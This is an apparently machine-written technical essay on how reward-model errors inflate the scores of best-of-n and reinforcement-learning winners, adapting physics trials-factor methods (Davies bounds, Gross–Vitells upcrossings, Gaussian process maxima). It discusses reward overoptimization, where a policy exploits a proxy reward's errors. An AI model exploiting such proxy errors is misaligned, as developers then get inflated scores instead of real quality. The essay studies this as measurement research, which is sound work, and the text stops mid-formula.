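# Trials Factors for Spurious Maxima in Learned Reward Models

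## Why the highest-scoring action is overrated

A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that predicts how good an action is. Developers train reward models because the quality they care about, such as whether a person would find an answer helpful, is too slow and expensive to check for every action. They then search for actions with high predicted scores, but when there are many candidates, the model is likely to overrate the one it scores highest. Particle physicists face the same problem when they scan a range of masses for a new particle and report the largest bump in the data. They correct for it with a trials factor, which measures how much the breadth of the scan raises the chance of a bump that large. A similar correction is harder to build for learned rewards, mainly because the possible actions often form a continuum, and it is unclear what should count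 as one trial.

### Reward models and the searches that use them

The best-known reward models score the responses of language models. In the standard procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model r to many such choices, usually assuming that annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the comparisons don't determine the scores' overall level.

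Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, which is a rule that gives every possible response a probability, and they call the starting version the reference policy. The training objective normally penalizes moving away from the reference policy, because a policy that drifts too far tends to produce responses that the reward model misjudges.

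Best-of-n sampling is a simpler search that needs no further training. It draws n responses independently from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this method. The number of trials appears to be n, so best-of-n is the natural place to start.

Studying overrating requires two scores for each response: the proxy reward, which the search maximizes, and the gold reward, which represents true quality. Human judgments are too expensive to supply the gold reward in bulk, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As the search for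 proxy reward went on, the gold reward rose and then fell, and they call the fall overoptimization.

### The winner's error

A response's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an error. If the error averages zero over responses from the reference policy, a response drawn at random from that policy gets an accurate score on average. But the highest-scoring response is overrated on average, because choosing the highest sum favours large positive errors as well as high gold rewards.

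*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where a firm might rank projects by their estimated value. In the paper's simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent normal variables with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the three overestimates the true value by 0.85 on average. With ten alternatives, the average overestimate rises to 1.54.

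The effect does not require equally good alternatives or normally distributed errors. Ben-Haim (2019) proves this in two steps in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let i be the alternative with the highest estimate and j the one with the highest true value, and define an alternative's error as its estimate minus its true value. Replacing i's true value with j's, which is at least as large, cannot increase the difference. Replacing i's estimate with j's, which is at most as large, cannot increase it either. The result is j's error, so i's error is at least as large as j's. The true values alone determine which alternative is j, so j's error averages zero. The error of i therefore averages zero or more.

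The expected disappointment depends on how far apart the alternatives' true values are. Smith and Winkler also simulated three alternatives with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, but the published figures were wrong. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them with larger ones. At Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as in the original article, even though the highest-scoring alternative is truly the best 73% of the time. It falls to 0.21 at Δ = 2 and 0.07 at Δ = 3. Larger differences in true value therefore reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the original article suggested.

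Positive correlation between the errors also reduces overrating. Suppose two equally good actions each get an estimate that is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one estimate is too high is 75%, and the higher-scoring action is overrated on average. If the errors always agree, the two actions amount to only one independent trial, so that chance is 50% and the average inflation is zero.

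Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities in the analysis of experiments. The first is the winner's estimate minus its true value. The second is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best available option. The third is regret, the true value lost by not choosing the best option, which equals the first quantity minus the second. Here, "overrated" refers to inflation, the expected gap between the winner's score and its own gold reward after subtracting any average error. Inflation can be large even when regret is zero, as when all candidates are equally good and the winner's score is still too high.

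### The size of the inflation when scores are Gaussian

Suppose the proxy rewards of responses from the reference policy are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. Suppose also that each proxy reward is the sum of a gold reward and an independent error, both Gaussian, and that the gold reward accounts for a share λ of the variance. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward x is then λx. Best-of-n selects a response using only the proxy rewards, so the same formula holds for the response it selects.

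All that is missing is the winner's expected score. Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. It has no simple closed form. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compute it numerically from its defining integral, m(n) = n∫xφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹dx, where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution; *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists it for every n up to 200. The best of n responses then has

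- expected proxy reward s·m(n),
- expected gold reward λ·s·m(n),
- inflation (1 − λ)·s·m(n).

| n | m(n) | √(2 ln n) | Inflation at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.77 s |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.25 s |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.62 s |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.93 s |

With λ = 0.5 and n = 100, the winner's score averages 2.51 s, of which 1.25 s is real and 1.25 s is error. The winner's error is smaller on average than the largest of the 100 errors, because the response with the largest error often doesn't have the highest score. The error has standard deviation √0.5·s, or 0.71 s, so the largest of 100 errors averages 0.71 × 2.51 = 1.77 s, and using that figure would overstate the inflation. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the inflation as √(V(1 − λ))·m(n), where V is the variance of the error. Since V = (1 − λ)s², this is the same formula, and the factor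 √(1 − λ) reduces the average largest error to the winner's average error.

The shortcut is still useful as an upper bound, because the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates, whatever the distribution of quality. The winner's error equals this bound when all candidates are equally good, so that λ = 0 and the scores differ only because of error. Statisticians call the hypothesis that there is no real effect anywhere the null.

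In the Gaussian model, the corrected estimate of the winner's quality is λ times its score, with no separate correction for the number of trials, n. Smith and Winkler recommend essentially this remedy, in which each estimate is treated as noisy and combined with a prior expectation, and the alternatives are ranked by the result. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. The objection has force for reward models, since λ would have to hold far out among the highest scores, where there are few data. There is also direct evidence against a constant λ, since it implies that the gold reward always rises with the proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues saw it fall. They conclude that either the errors violate the model's assumptions or something besides independent noise is involved. A ceiling that depends only on the size of the errors and the number of independent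 chances would at least not require knowing how quality is distributed.

### Local and global p-values

Physicists usually ask how surprising the largest of many fluctuations is. The standard measure is the p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, distinguish two versions. The local p-value is the probability of an excess at least that large at the one place where it appeared, and the global p-value is the probability of one anywhere in the search. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

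When the ATLAS experiment reported the Higgs boson, the excess had a local p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, or 5.9 standard deviations. Across the full range of masses the physicists had searched, 110 to 600 GeV, the global p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1 standard deviations. The trials factor was thus about 100. The Higgs excess was still clearly significant after this correction, but weaker claims often were not. Grosso and colleagues recall a 1968 survey in which Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that particle physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A four-sigma fluctuation has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, so several should have appeared each year by chance.

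Two textbook corrections apply to a search of N separate tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value, p, by N, which gives an upper bound on the global p-value regardless of how the tests depend on one another. The Šidák correction, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, is exact when the tests are independent. With N = 100 and p = 0.001, the two corrections give 0.100 and 0.095, and they agree more closely as p shrinks.

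Neither formula is accurate when the tests are correlated. Suppose the 100 tests are really ten distinct tests, each repeated ten times under different names. The global p-value is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.01, and Bonferroni's bound is ten times too large. The effective number of trials, meaning the number of independent tests that would give the same global p-value, is ten. Real searches rarely divide into exact copies like this. In a scan over mass, for example, neighbouring positions share most of their data, and the correlation fades gradually with distance. Physicists still obtain an effective number for such scans, most often with a method by Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells that counts how often the scanned curve rises through a low level in simulated data.

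### Two corrections that both depend on N

The trials factor and the correction for inflation are easy to confuse because both depend on a number of trials, N. The trials factor multiplies a tail probability by roughly N, while the correction for inflation subtracts at most about σ√(2 ln N) from the reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the error.

The square root of a logarithm comes from a short argument set out in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025). If M is the largest of N errors, Jensen's inequality gives e^(δE[M]) ≤ E[e^(δM)] for any δ > 0. The right side is at most the sum of E[e^(δX)] over the N errors X, and for Gaussian errors that sum is at most N·e^(σ²δ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by δ bounds E[M] by (ln N)/δ + σ²δ/2, which is smallest at δ = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). The argument does not assume that the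 errors are independent. Correlated errors obey the same bound, and independent ones come closest to it when N is large, as *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) points out.

A mistake in N affects the p-value correction far more than the inflation correction. Going from 100 trials to 200 doubles a small global p-value but raises m(N) only from 2.51 to 2.75, less than 10%. Someone who believes that N is 1,000 when it is 100 will get the p-value wrong by a factor of ten and the inflation wrong by 29%. A crude count of trials is therefore enough to estimate how far to discount a high score.

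This insensitivity makes it hard to infer the number of trials from a measured inflation, because small errors in the inflation or the formula become large errors in N. DasGupta and colleagues recommend against approximating m(n) by √(2 ln n) unless n is enormous. At n = 500, the true value is 3.04 and the approximation gives 3.53. An analyst who observed an average maximum of 3.04 and inverted the approximation would infer about 100 trials, a fifth of the real number.

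When errors are correlated, the effective number of independent candidates depends on the quantity being calculated. Take 1,000 equally good candidates whose errors are standard normal variables. Half of each error's variance comes from a component shared by all candidates and half from an independent component. The shared component moves every score together and averages zero, so the expected maximum is √0.5 × 3.24 = 2.29, the same as for about 56 independent draws. Numerical integration over the shared component gives a probability of about 0.012 that the maximum exceeds 4, against 0.000032 for a single candidate. The effective number, or trials factor, is therefore roughly 380 at this threshold. It is roughly 700 at a threshold of 5 and approaches 1,000 as the threshold rises. An analyst who used 56 to correct a p-value at 5 standard deviations would get a result more than ten times too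 small.

### Measuring a search that has no n

Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step and does not provide a value of n. Researchers commonly measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the reference policy π_ref. This is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π, measured in nats. A divergence of zero means that the policies are identical, and a large one means that the optimized policy often produces responses that the reference policy would rarely produce.

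The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy has a standard value, ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n draws its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/n. This gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. For large n, the divergence is close to ln n − 1.

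Beirami and colleagues show that this value is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long texts but not for short answers. The bound also holds for a continuum of outputs, an extension that Beirami and colleagues credit to Youssef Mroueh. His *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives matching bounds for several other measures of divergence.

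### The question and four positions on it

A Bonferroni correction counts every action, so in a continuous action space the count is infinite. But nearby actions get nearly the same error, so the number of independent chances to overrate an action may well be finite. There are four positions on whether anyone can estimate that number for a learned reward model and whether it would predict how much the chosen action is overrated.

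- **Count regions.** The error varies smoothly over the space of actions, so one can work out how many roughly independent regions the space contains, as physicists do for a range of masses.
- **Count information.** The size of the space is beside the point, and what limits the inflation is how much information the search uses in making its choice, which one can measure in nats.
- **Look at the tail.** The number of trials matters less than how quickly the probability of very large errors falls off, because with a heavy enough tail a modest search already finds disastrous errors.
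- **Measure instead of counting.** An effective number is an unnecessary detour, since one can estimate the inflation directly, by scoring the chosen actions again with independent data or by running the whole search on simulated scores that contain only error.

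## First position: count the distinct regions of the action space

Supporters of the first position want to count the regions of the action space where a reward model's error can be high independently of its error in other regions, using the procedure physicists apply to a range of masses.

### Dearnaley's proposal

*Approximately Bayesian Reasoning*, an essay Roger Dearnaley posted on the online forum LessWrong on 26 January 2024, considers an agent that estimates the utility of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate. Estimated utility here corresponds to proxy reward. Dearnaley argues that when the options form a continuum, those with nearly the same parameters have nearly the same error and do not count as separate draws. The effective number of draws may be hard to estimate, but he thinks it follows in principle from the form of the utility function and how that function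 depends on the agent's uncertain beliefs.

His remedy is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of each option's error from that option's estimate. The multiple grows with the number of options. He suggests 2 for about 40 options and 5 for about 200,000, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

The first figure, 2σ for 40 options, is about right: one normal error in 44 exceeds +2σ, and the largest of 40 averages 2.16σ. The second, 5σ for 200,000 options, is too high. One error in 200,000 exceeds +4.4σ, the largest of 200,000 averages about 4.5σ, and only one in 3.5 million exceeds +5σ. Dearnaley also describes the 5σ deduction as a 99.999% confidence bound, but a two-sided bound at that level lies at 4.4σ. Using 5σ makes the deduction only 10 to 15% too large, and he says that an order-of-magnitude count of the options is good enough.

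Dearnaley proposes a way to count the options that have a realistic chance of winning. The agent draws error bars of ±5σ around all 200,000 estimates and counts the options whose bars overlap enough that they could still win. It converts this smaller count into a smaller multiple of σ, redraws the bars and repeats. Since the multiple changes slowly with the count, the process should settle quickly, and the starting number hardly matters. The correlation between the remaining options' errors is still hard to estimate.

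Dearnaley also claims in the essay that the number of independent errors in the agent's beliefs effectively caps the number of independent draws. This looks wrong, or at least needs a restriction, because options can combine the same few errors in different proportions. Suppose there are 20 independent standard normal errors, and each option's error is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose squares add up to 1. If every such set of weights is available, the largest error averages 4.4, about the same as for 100,000 independent draws. The gap between the number of independent errors and the effective number of trials widens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

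### When the deduction changes the decision

Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but subtracting a multiple of each score's error width can change it. Suppose the top two of 40 options are A, with an estimate of 3.0, and B, with an estimate of 2.5. If both have an error width of 1, deducting 2.16 widths leaves A at 0.84 and B at 0.34, so A still ranks first. If B's width is 0.5, its deduction is 1.08, which leaves it at 1.42 and puts it ahead of A.

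The correction matters in one other case, when the agent has a fallback. Suppose both widths are 1 again, and the agent can also take a safe option it knows is worth 1.0. It would choose A based on the raw estimate of 3.0, but the safe option based on the corrected estimate of 0.84. For a language model, the fallback could be declining to answer or passing the question to a person. The developer then has to place the fallback on the same scale as the scores, which takes some extra work because comparisons do not determine a reward model's overall level.

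So if a reward model's error is about equally wide everywhere, even a perfect count of regions wouldn't help the developer choose between responses. The developer could use it only to judge how much of the winning score to believe. The trials factor in physics has the same limitation, since it multiplies the p-value of the largest bump without changing the bump's location. But this matters less in physics, because physicists mostly want to know whether the bump is real.

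### From upcrossings to a global p-value

Physicists base their count on work that the statistician R. B. Davies published in 1977 and 1987. Let θ be the position in the scan, such as a mass, and let Z(θ) be the height of the best-fitting bump at θ divided by its standard error. Under the null hypothesis, Z(θ) is approximately standard normal at each position and traces a smooth random curve across the range.

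There are two ways for the curve to exceed a level u somewhere in the range. It may already be above u at the left edge, which has a probability equal to the local p-value. Otherwise it must start below u and rise through it at least once. The probability of at least one such upcrossing is no larger than the expected number of upcrossings, E[N(u)]. This gives the Davies bound:

global p-value ≤ local p-value + E[N(u)].

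At high levels the bound is nearly exact, because a curve that crosses at all almost always crosses only once.

To find E[N(u)], consider a short interval of length dθ. A curve with upward slope v crosses u within the interval if it starts less than v·dθ below u, which has probability φ(u)·v·dθ, where φ is the normal density. If Z is a Gaussian process with variance 1 everywhere, its slope at a point is independent of its height there. Call the variance of the slope λ(θ), which has nothing to do with the λ used earlier for the share of real quality in the variance. The average of the slope, with downward slopes counted as zero, is √(λ/2π). Multiplying by φ(u) and adding up the intervals gives

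E[N(u)] = (1/2π)·e^(−u²/2)·∫√λ(θ) dθ.

The integral measures how much the curve wiggles over the range. It depends on the search and can be hard to calculate, but the factor e^(−u²/2) is the same for every search of this kind.

In *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, Gross and Vitells (2010) turn this into a method that avoids the integral. They use q = Z², which counts deficits as well as excesses, so a level c for q corresponds to u = √c.

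1. Simulate a small number of data sets that contain only background, and compute q across the whole range for each.
2. Count how often each curve rises through a low level c₀, and take the average.
3. Multiply the average by e^(−(c−c₀)/2) to get the expected number of upcrossings at the observed height c.
4. Add the local p-value.

The second step reduces the number of simulations needed. Measuring the probability of a 5σ fluctuation directly takes about ten million simulations because such fluctuations are rare, but almost every simulated curve crosses a low level several times.

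Gross and Vitells tested the recipe on an artificial search for a Gaussian bump on a smooth background, at masses from 0 to 120. The bump's width grew with mass, as it would in a detector whose resolution worsens with mass. In 100 simulations, the curve rose through c₀ = 0.5 an average of 4.34 ± 0.11 times. Extrapolating down to c = 0 multiplies this by e^0.25 and gives what they call the effective number of independent search regions, 5.58 ± 0.14. They also ran about a million simulations to measure the tail directly, and the predicted p-values matched it very well at high levels.

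An effective number of 5.58 regions does not mean a trials factor of 5.58. Write R for the number of regions. At high levels the expected number of upcrossings is R·e^(−Z²/2), and the local p-value, counting both signs, is about 2e^(−Z²/2)/(Z√(2π)). Dividing the first by the second and adding 1 gives

trials factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2)·R·Z.

For R = 5.58, the trials factor is about 22 at 3σ and 36 at 5σ. It grows with Z because the search also adjusts its position within each region. If the curve has height Z and slope Z′ near a high peak, moving to the top raises q from Z² to about Z² + Z′²/λ. The maximum in each region therefore behaves like the sum of two squared normal variables, which has a heavier tail than one squared normal variable.

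Inflation calls for yet another number. The same upcrossing formula, applied to excesses only, gives a median of roughly 1.7 standard deviations for the highest point of the curve, about what 15 independent draws would give. So one search has 5.58 regions but behaves like about 15 trials for its typical maximum and like 36 for a 5σ excess.

### Cheaper estimates of the same quantity

Davies had already found a method that needs no simulations. As Grosso and colleagues describe it, the analyst adds up the sizes of all the rises and falls in the single observed curve to get its total variation V. For a curve with maximum M, the global p-value is then about Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works because a curve's average steepness is proportional to √λ, so V can replace the unknown integral. In one of Davies's regression examples, a test that ignored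 the scan had a false-positive rate of 20.8% instead of the intended 5%.

Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, use the shape of the observed peak instead. A Bayesian judges the hypothesis "there is a bump somewhere" by its average likelihood over all positions in the range, not by its best likelihood. If the range has length D and the likelihood is concentrated in a Gaussian peak of width w, the average is smaller than the best value by a factor of

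N = D/(√(2π)·w).

This is the ratio of the prior volume (the positions considered at the start) to the posterior volume (the positions that the data still allow). Bayer and Seljak identify it with the trials factor.

The region count agrees with Davies. For a smooth Gaussian process with constant λ, a high peak has width w = 1/(Z√λ), so N = D·Z·√λ/√(2π). Multiplying N by the one-sided local p-value, e^(−Z²/2)/(Z√(2π)), gives D·√λ·e^(−Z²/2)/(2π), which is the expected number of upcrossings.

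Bayer and Seljak then give each peak a corrected score, q_S = Z² − 2 ln N + ln(2πZ²), and convert the highest corrected score into a global p-value, 1 − exp(−e^(−q_S/2)). They derive the p-value formula by dividing the range into more and more independent pieces and applying the Šidák correction, so it remains accurate when the p-value is not small. Their prior for the size of the signal depends on the size observed, which a strict Bayesian might object to. Bayer and Seljak defend this prior on the grounds that it allows a signal of any size without adding a second penalty for the search.

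Unlike deducting the same amount from every peak, this correction can change which peak ranks highest. A peak of 3.9 standard deviations gets a higher corrected score than one of 4.0 if it is three times as broad, because its 2 ln N is lower by 2.2 and its Z² is lower by only 0.8. Applied to a reward model, the rule would favour actions on broad plateaus of proxy reward over actions on narrow spikes. This seems sensible if spurious maxima tend to be narrow, which nothing in the physics shows.

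Grosso and colleagues compared several methods on one artificial search for a bump of width 0.2 in a range of length 10. The table gives the trials factor for an excess of 3.2 standard deviations, with the curve evaluated at 350 positions.

| Method | Simulations used | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation of the maximum | 300,000 | 50.2 ± 0.5 |
| Upcrossings counted at the observed height | 300,000 | 50.8 ± 0.5 |
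| Gross–Vitells, counted at c₀ = 0.5 | 300,000 | 52.08 ± 0.02 |
| Bayer–Seljak | none | 52.2 on average, with a spread of 10 between data sets |

The methods agree to within about 4%. The Gross–Vitells estimate is slightly high because the number of upcrossings falls a little faster than the extrapolation assumes, but its statistical error is more than twenty times smaller than direct simulation's. With only 100 simulations, the Gross–Vitells error would still be about 1, whereas direct simulation would produce around four exceedances.

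*Self-Calibrating the Look-Elsewhere Effect* (Bayer, Seljak and Robnik, 2021) corrects for the number of trials without simulations or peak widths. A wide scan produces many peaks, and nearly all of them are noise. If the n-th highest peak has height τ, then n peaks reach at least τ, and n can replace the simulated number of upcrossings at that level. When position is the only unknown apart from the signal's size, the corrected score is q̂ − τ − 2 ln n, where q̂ is the height of the highest peak. With n = 2, this is close to the gap between the top two peaks. In one example, an artificial signal had q̂ = 46.6, or 6.8σ before correction, and the second peak reached about 18. The true corrected significance was 5.4σ. The estimate was 0.6σ too low at n = 2 and settled by about n = 5. In tests on pure noise, the p-value had a typical error of 20% at n = 20.

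Real signals among the lesser peaks raise τ, so the method then understates the significance of the highest one. Bayer and colleagues regard this as a safe way to err, and in astronomy it usually is, because real signals are few. With reward models it would be a serious problem. Most high-scoring responses score well partly because they are good, so the lesser peaks would calibrate the method to both quality and error. For data from the Kepler space telescope, shuffling the time intervals solved this by destroying the regular dips that planets cause, leaving only noise peaks. A reward model would need an equivalent shuffle that removes quality from the scores and leaves the error unchanged.

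The last variant replaces the simulated curves with a statistical model of them. In *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor*, Ananiev and Read (2022) treat Z as a Gaussian process with zero mean, so the covariances between positions determine it completely. To estimate the covariances, they take the expected background, raise one bin by one standard deviation, and compute the resulting curve. They repeat this for each bin. For every pair of positions, they multiply each curve's values at the two positions and sum the products over all the curves, then rescale so that every variance is 1. This required 155 data sets for the Gross–Vitells search and 61 for a model based on the search for Higgs bosons decaying to two photons. On a laptop, fitting the 61 curves took 23 seconds, and drawing ten million random curves from the fitted process took another 27. Fitting 1,000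 ordinary simulations took nine and a half minutes.

For the Gross–Vitells search, Ananiev and Read counted 4.3071 ± 0.0016 upcrossings at the same low level, consistent with the original 4.34 ± 0.11. At high significance, their method departed from direct simulation in that search, which they attribute to the data being counts with a skewed rather than Gaussian distribution. Any count of upcrossings also comes out too low on a coarse grid. In their tests, this happened once the grid spacing exceeded about a third of the distance over which the curve stays correlated.

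Of these variants, the fitted process seems best suited to reward models. It needs only the covariance of the errors between pairs of actions, so the actions don't have to lie along a line. Random draws from it also give the expected maximum without a trials factor.

### The recipe for a reward model

The physicists' method is easiest to transfer when the action is a single number. Suppose a robot arm can move at any speed within some range, and developers have trained a reward model on people's comparisons of recorded movements. Each part of the method then needs a counterpart in this example.

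The field is the random curve whose maximum matters. Here it is the standardized error, calculated by subtracting the average error from the error at each speed and dividing the result by the error's standard deviation at that speed. In physics, large-sample theory guarantees that the field has a variance of 1 at every mass. No such theorem covers reward models, so developers would have to estimate the standard deviation at each speed, perhaps from the disagreement between several models trained on resampled comparisons. Text responses also do not lie along a line, so someone would have to choose a numerical representation in which nearby responses have similar errors.

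The null hypothesis is that all speeds are equally good. In the usual model of comparisons, people shown two equally good movements choose each with probability one half. Developers could therefore simulate the null by replacing every recorded choice with a coin toss, retraining the reward model and computing its scores over the whole range of speeds. A hundred repetitions would match the number Gross and Vitells used. It is uncertain whether coin tosses reproduce the errors of a model trained on real choices, and the result depends heavily on this.

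The level can be the same as in physics, 0.7 standard deviations, which corresponds to c₀ = 0.5. Developers would count how often the simulated scores rise through it and extrapolate. With little extra computation, they could test the extrapolation by counting at a second level. If the scores behave like a Gaussian process, upcrossings at 2 standard deviations should be 17% as frequent as at 0.7. A clearly higher percentage would mean that large errors are more common than in a Gaussian process, and that the extrapolation would underestimate how often the scores cross still higher levels.

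Grosso and colleagues doubt that the shortcut works for machine-learned statistics. They point out that when a flexible model learns from the data what counts as an anomaly, the null distribution generally lacks the standard form, so physicists can't extrapolate from a low level and have to sample the tail directly. At 5σ, this takes about ten million simulations, each with its own retraining. Their case differs from the robot arm in that their model adapts to the same data it tests, while the reward model is fixed before the search over speeds begins. But the coin-toss simulations also involve retraining, and a neural network's errors need not form a Gaussian process.

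In an ordinary search, the trials factor depends on the width of the bump that the analyst fits, because a narrower template makes the curve wiggle faster. The usual rule of thumb, range divided by width, is accurate at about 3σ but too low by a third at 5σ. Grosso and colleagues warn in the same review that a neural network's resolution emerges from its architecture, regularization (constraints that keep the learned function simple) and course of training, so developers can't set it directly. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons could therefore have different numbers of regions. If one model's errors vary over half the distance that the other's do, it has twice as many regions along a line. That doubling would raise the typical maximum by only a few tenths of a standard deviation, but in many dimensions the number of regions could grow by a far larger factor.

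Best-of-n sampling evaluates n scattered points, so it resembles a scan on a coarse grid more than a continuous one. Grosso and colleagues found that when grid points are too far apart to be correlated, the trials factor is close to the number of points, and the Gross–Vitells estimate extrapolated from c₀ = 0.5 is about twice as high. The estimate becomes useful when the points are dense enough to resolve each peak, where the number of points far overestimates the trials factor. For best-of-n, n is a reasonable count as long as the responses are few and varied. The number of regions would matter only once further samples mostly landed near earlier ones.

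### What counts as "elsewhere"

Physicists who agree on the mathematics can still disagree about the trials factor, because they have to decide how much searching to include. Grosso and colleagues distinguish three scopes: one distribution scanned over a range, a set of analyses run in parallel, and everything an experiment or laboratory does. A graduate student would naturally use the first and a laboratory's director, in principle, the last, so the same 3σ excess may be notable to the student but unremarkable to the director.

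The choice of range is debatable even for a single scan. Before the discovery of the Higgs boson, an earlier collider had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence, so starting the scan at 114.4 GeV would have reduced the trials factor. Grosso and colleagues prefer to include the excluded masses, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. The range can change the trials factor considerably. For the Higgs boson, it was about 12 in the CMS search over 110 to 145 GeV and about 100 in the ATLAS search over 110 to 600 GeV.

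Nobody formally corrects for all the analyses at a laboratory. Physicists instead require 5σ, a threshold high enough to allow for searches they cannot count. By convention, they apply it to the local significance. Grosso and colleagues propose applying it to the global significance of each analysis, so that the margin covers only searches beyond that analysis. They also ask physicists to state which definition of "elsewhere" each analysis used, since a global p-value means little without one.

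The same question arises about prompts when using a reward model. Suppose a developer uses best-of-100 on 10,000 prompts, all responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The winner for a typical prompt has the largest of 100 errors and is overrated by 2.5. The most overrated winner across all the prompts has the largest of a million errors and is overrated by about 4.9. A developer estimating average quality needs the first figure, while one worried that a single badly overrated answer could do serious harm needs the second. Trying several reward models and keeping the one with the best-looking results is also part of the search.

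The excluded masses also have a counterpart in the vast number of possible responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. Best-of-n will practically never draw them, but reinforcement learning can make them common if they score well. A count of regions based on the action space alone is the same for both searches.

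## The first position in many dimensions: maxima of Gaussian processes

The speed of a robot arm is one number, but most actions take more than one to describe. An arm with seven joints needs seven angles, and a numerical representation of a text may have hundreds of coordinates. Supporters of the first position can still count regions in such a space if they assume the reward model's error is a Gaussian process over actions. Suppose the error has mean zero and standard deviation 1 everywhere. The kernel, which gives the covariance between the errors at any two actions, then determines how large the error's maximum tends to be.

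*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) describes the most common choice, the squared-exponential kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between the two actions. The correlation length ℓ sets how fast the correlation between their errors falls with distance, to 0.61 at ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. The kernel is stationary, which means it depends only on the separation between the actions.

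### Rice's formula on a line

For a stationary process, the integral in the upcrossing formula is just the length of the range times a constant. The result is known as Rice's formula, after Stephen Rice, who published it in 1944. With a squared-exponential kernel, the expected number of upcrossings of level u on a line of length L is

E[N(u)] = (L/2πℓ)·e^(−u²/2).

Take a line 100 correlation lengths long. The Davies bound then gives the following trials factors.

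| Level u | Local p-value | Expected upcrossings | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 0.177 | 132 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.34 × 10⁻³ | 170 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 208 |

The bound is loosest at 3σ. If crossings are independent, the 3σ figure falls to about 121, and the other two hardly change.

The effective number of trials depends on the space and grows with the level, as in Gross and Vitells's search. At the median height of the highest point, about 2.5, the line behaves like roughly 115 independent draws. A peak of height u is about ℓ/u wide, so the line has room for more separate peaks at 5σ than at 3σ. Ananiev and Read saw this narrowing when they drew a million random curves and measured the highest peak of each.

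### From upcrossings to the Euler characteristic

A surface has no left-to-right order, so upcrossings are not defined on it. Mathematicians instead use the excursion set, which is the set of points where the process exceeds u. On a map of hills, this is the land above a given contour. In two dimensions, the Euler characteristic of the excursion set is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes.

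At a low level, the land above the contour is full of holes, and its Euler characteristic means little. As the level rises, the holes disappear and only isolated hilltops remain, so the Euler characteristic counts hilltops. At a still higher level, there is usually no hilltop and occasionally one. The Euler characteristic is then nearly always 0 or 1, so its expected value is approximately the probability that it is 1, which is approximately the global p-value.

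The expected value has an exact formula at every level, which Vitells and Gross (2011), in *Estimating the significance of a signal in a multi-dimensional search*, take from a 2007 book by Robert Adler and Jonathan Taylor. It is a sum with one term for each dimension from 0 to d. Each term multiplies a constant, which depends on the space and the kernel, by a known function of u. For a d-dimensional cube with sides of length L and a squared-exponential kernel, the sum is

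P(Z > u) + Σⱼ C(d, j)·(L/ℓ)ʲ·Hⱼ₋₁(u)·e^(−u²/2)/(2π)^((j+1)/2),

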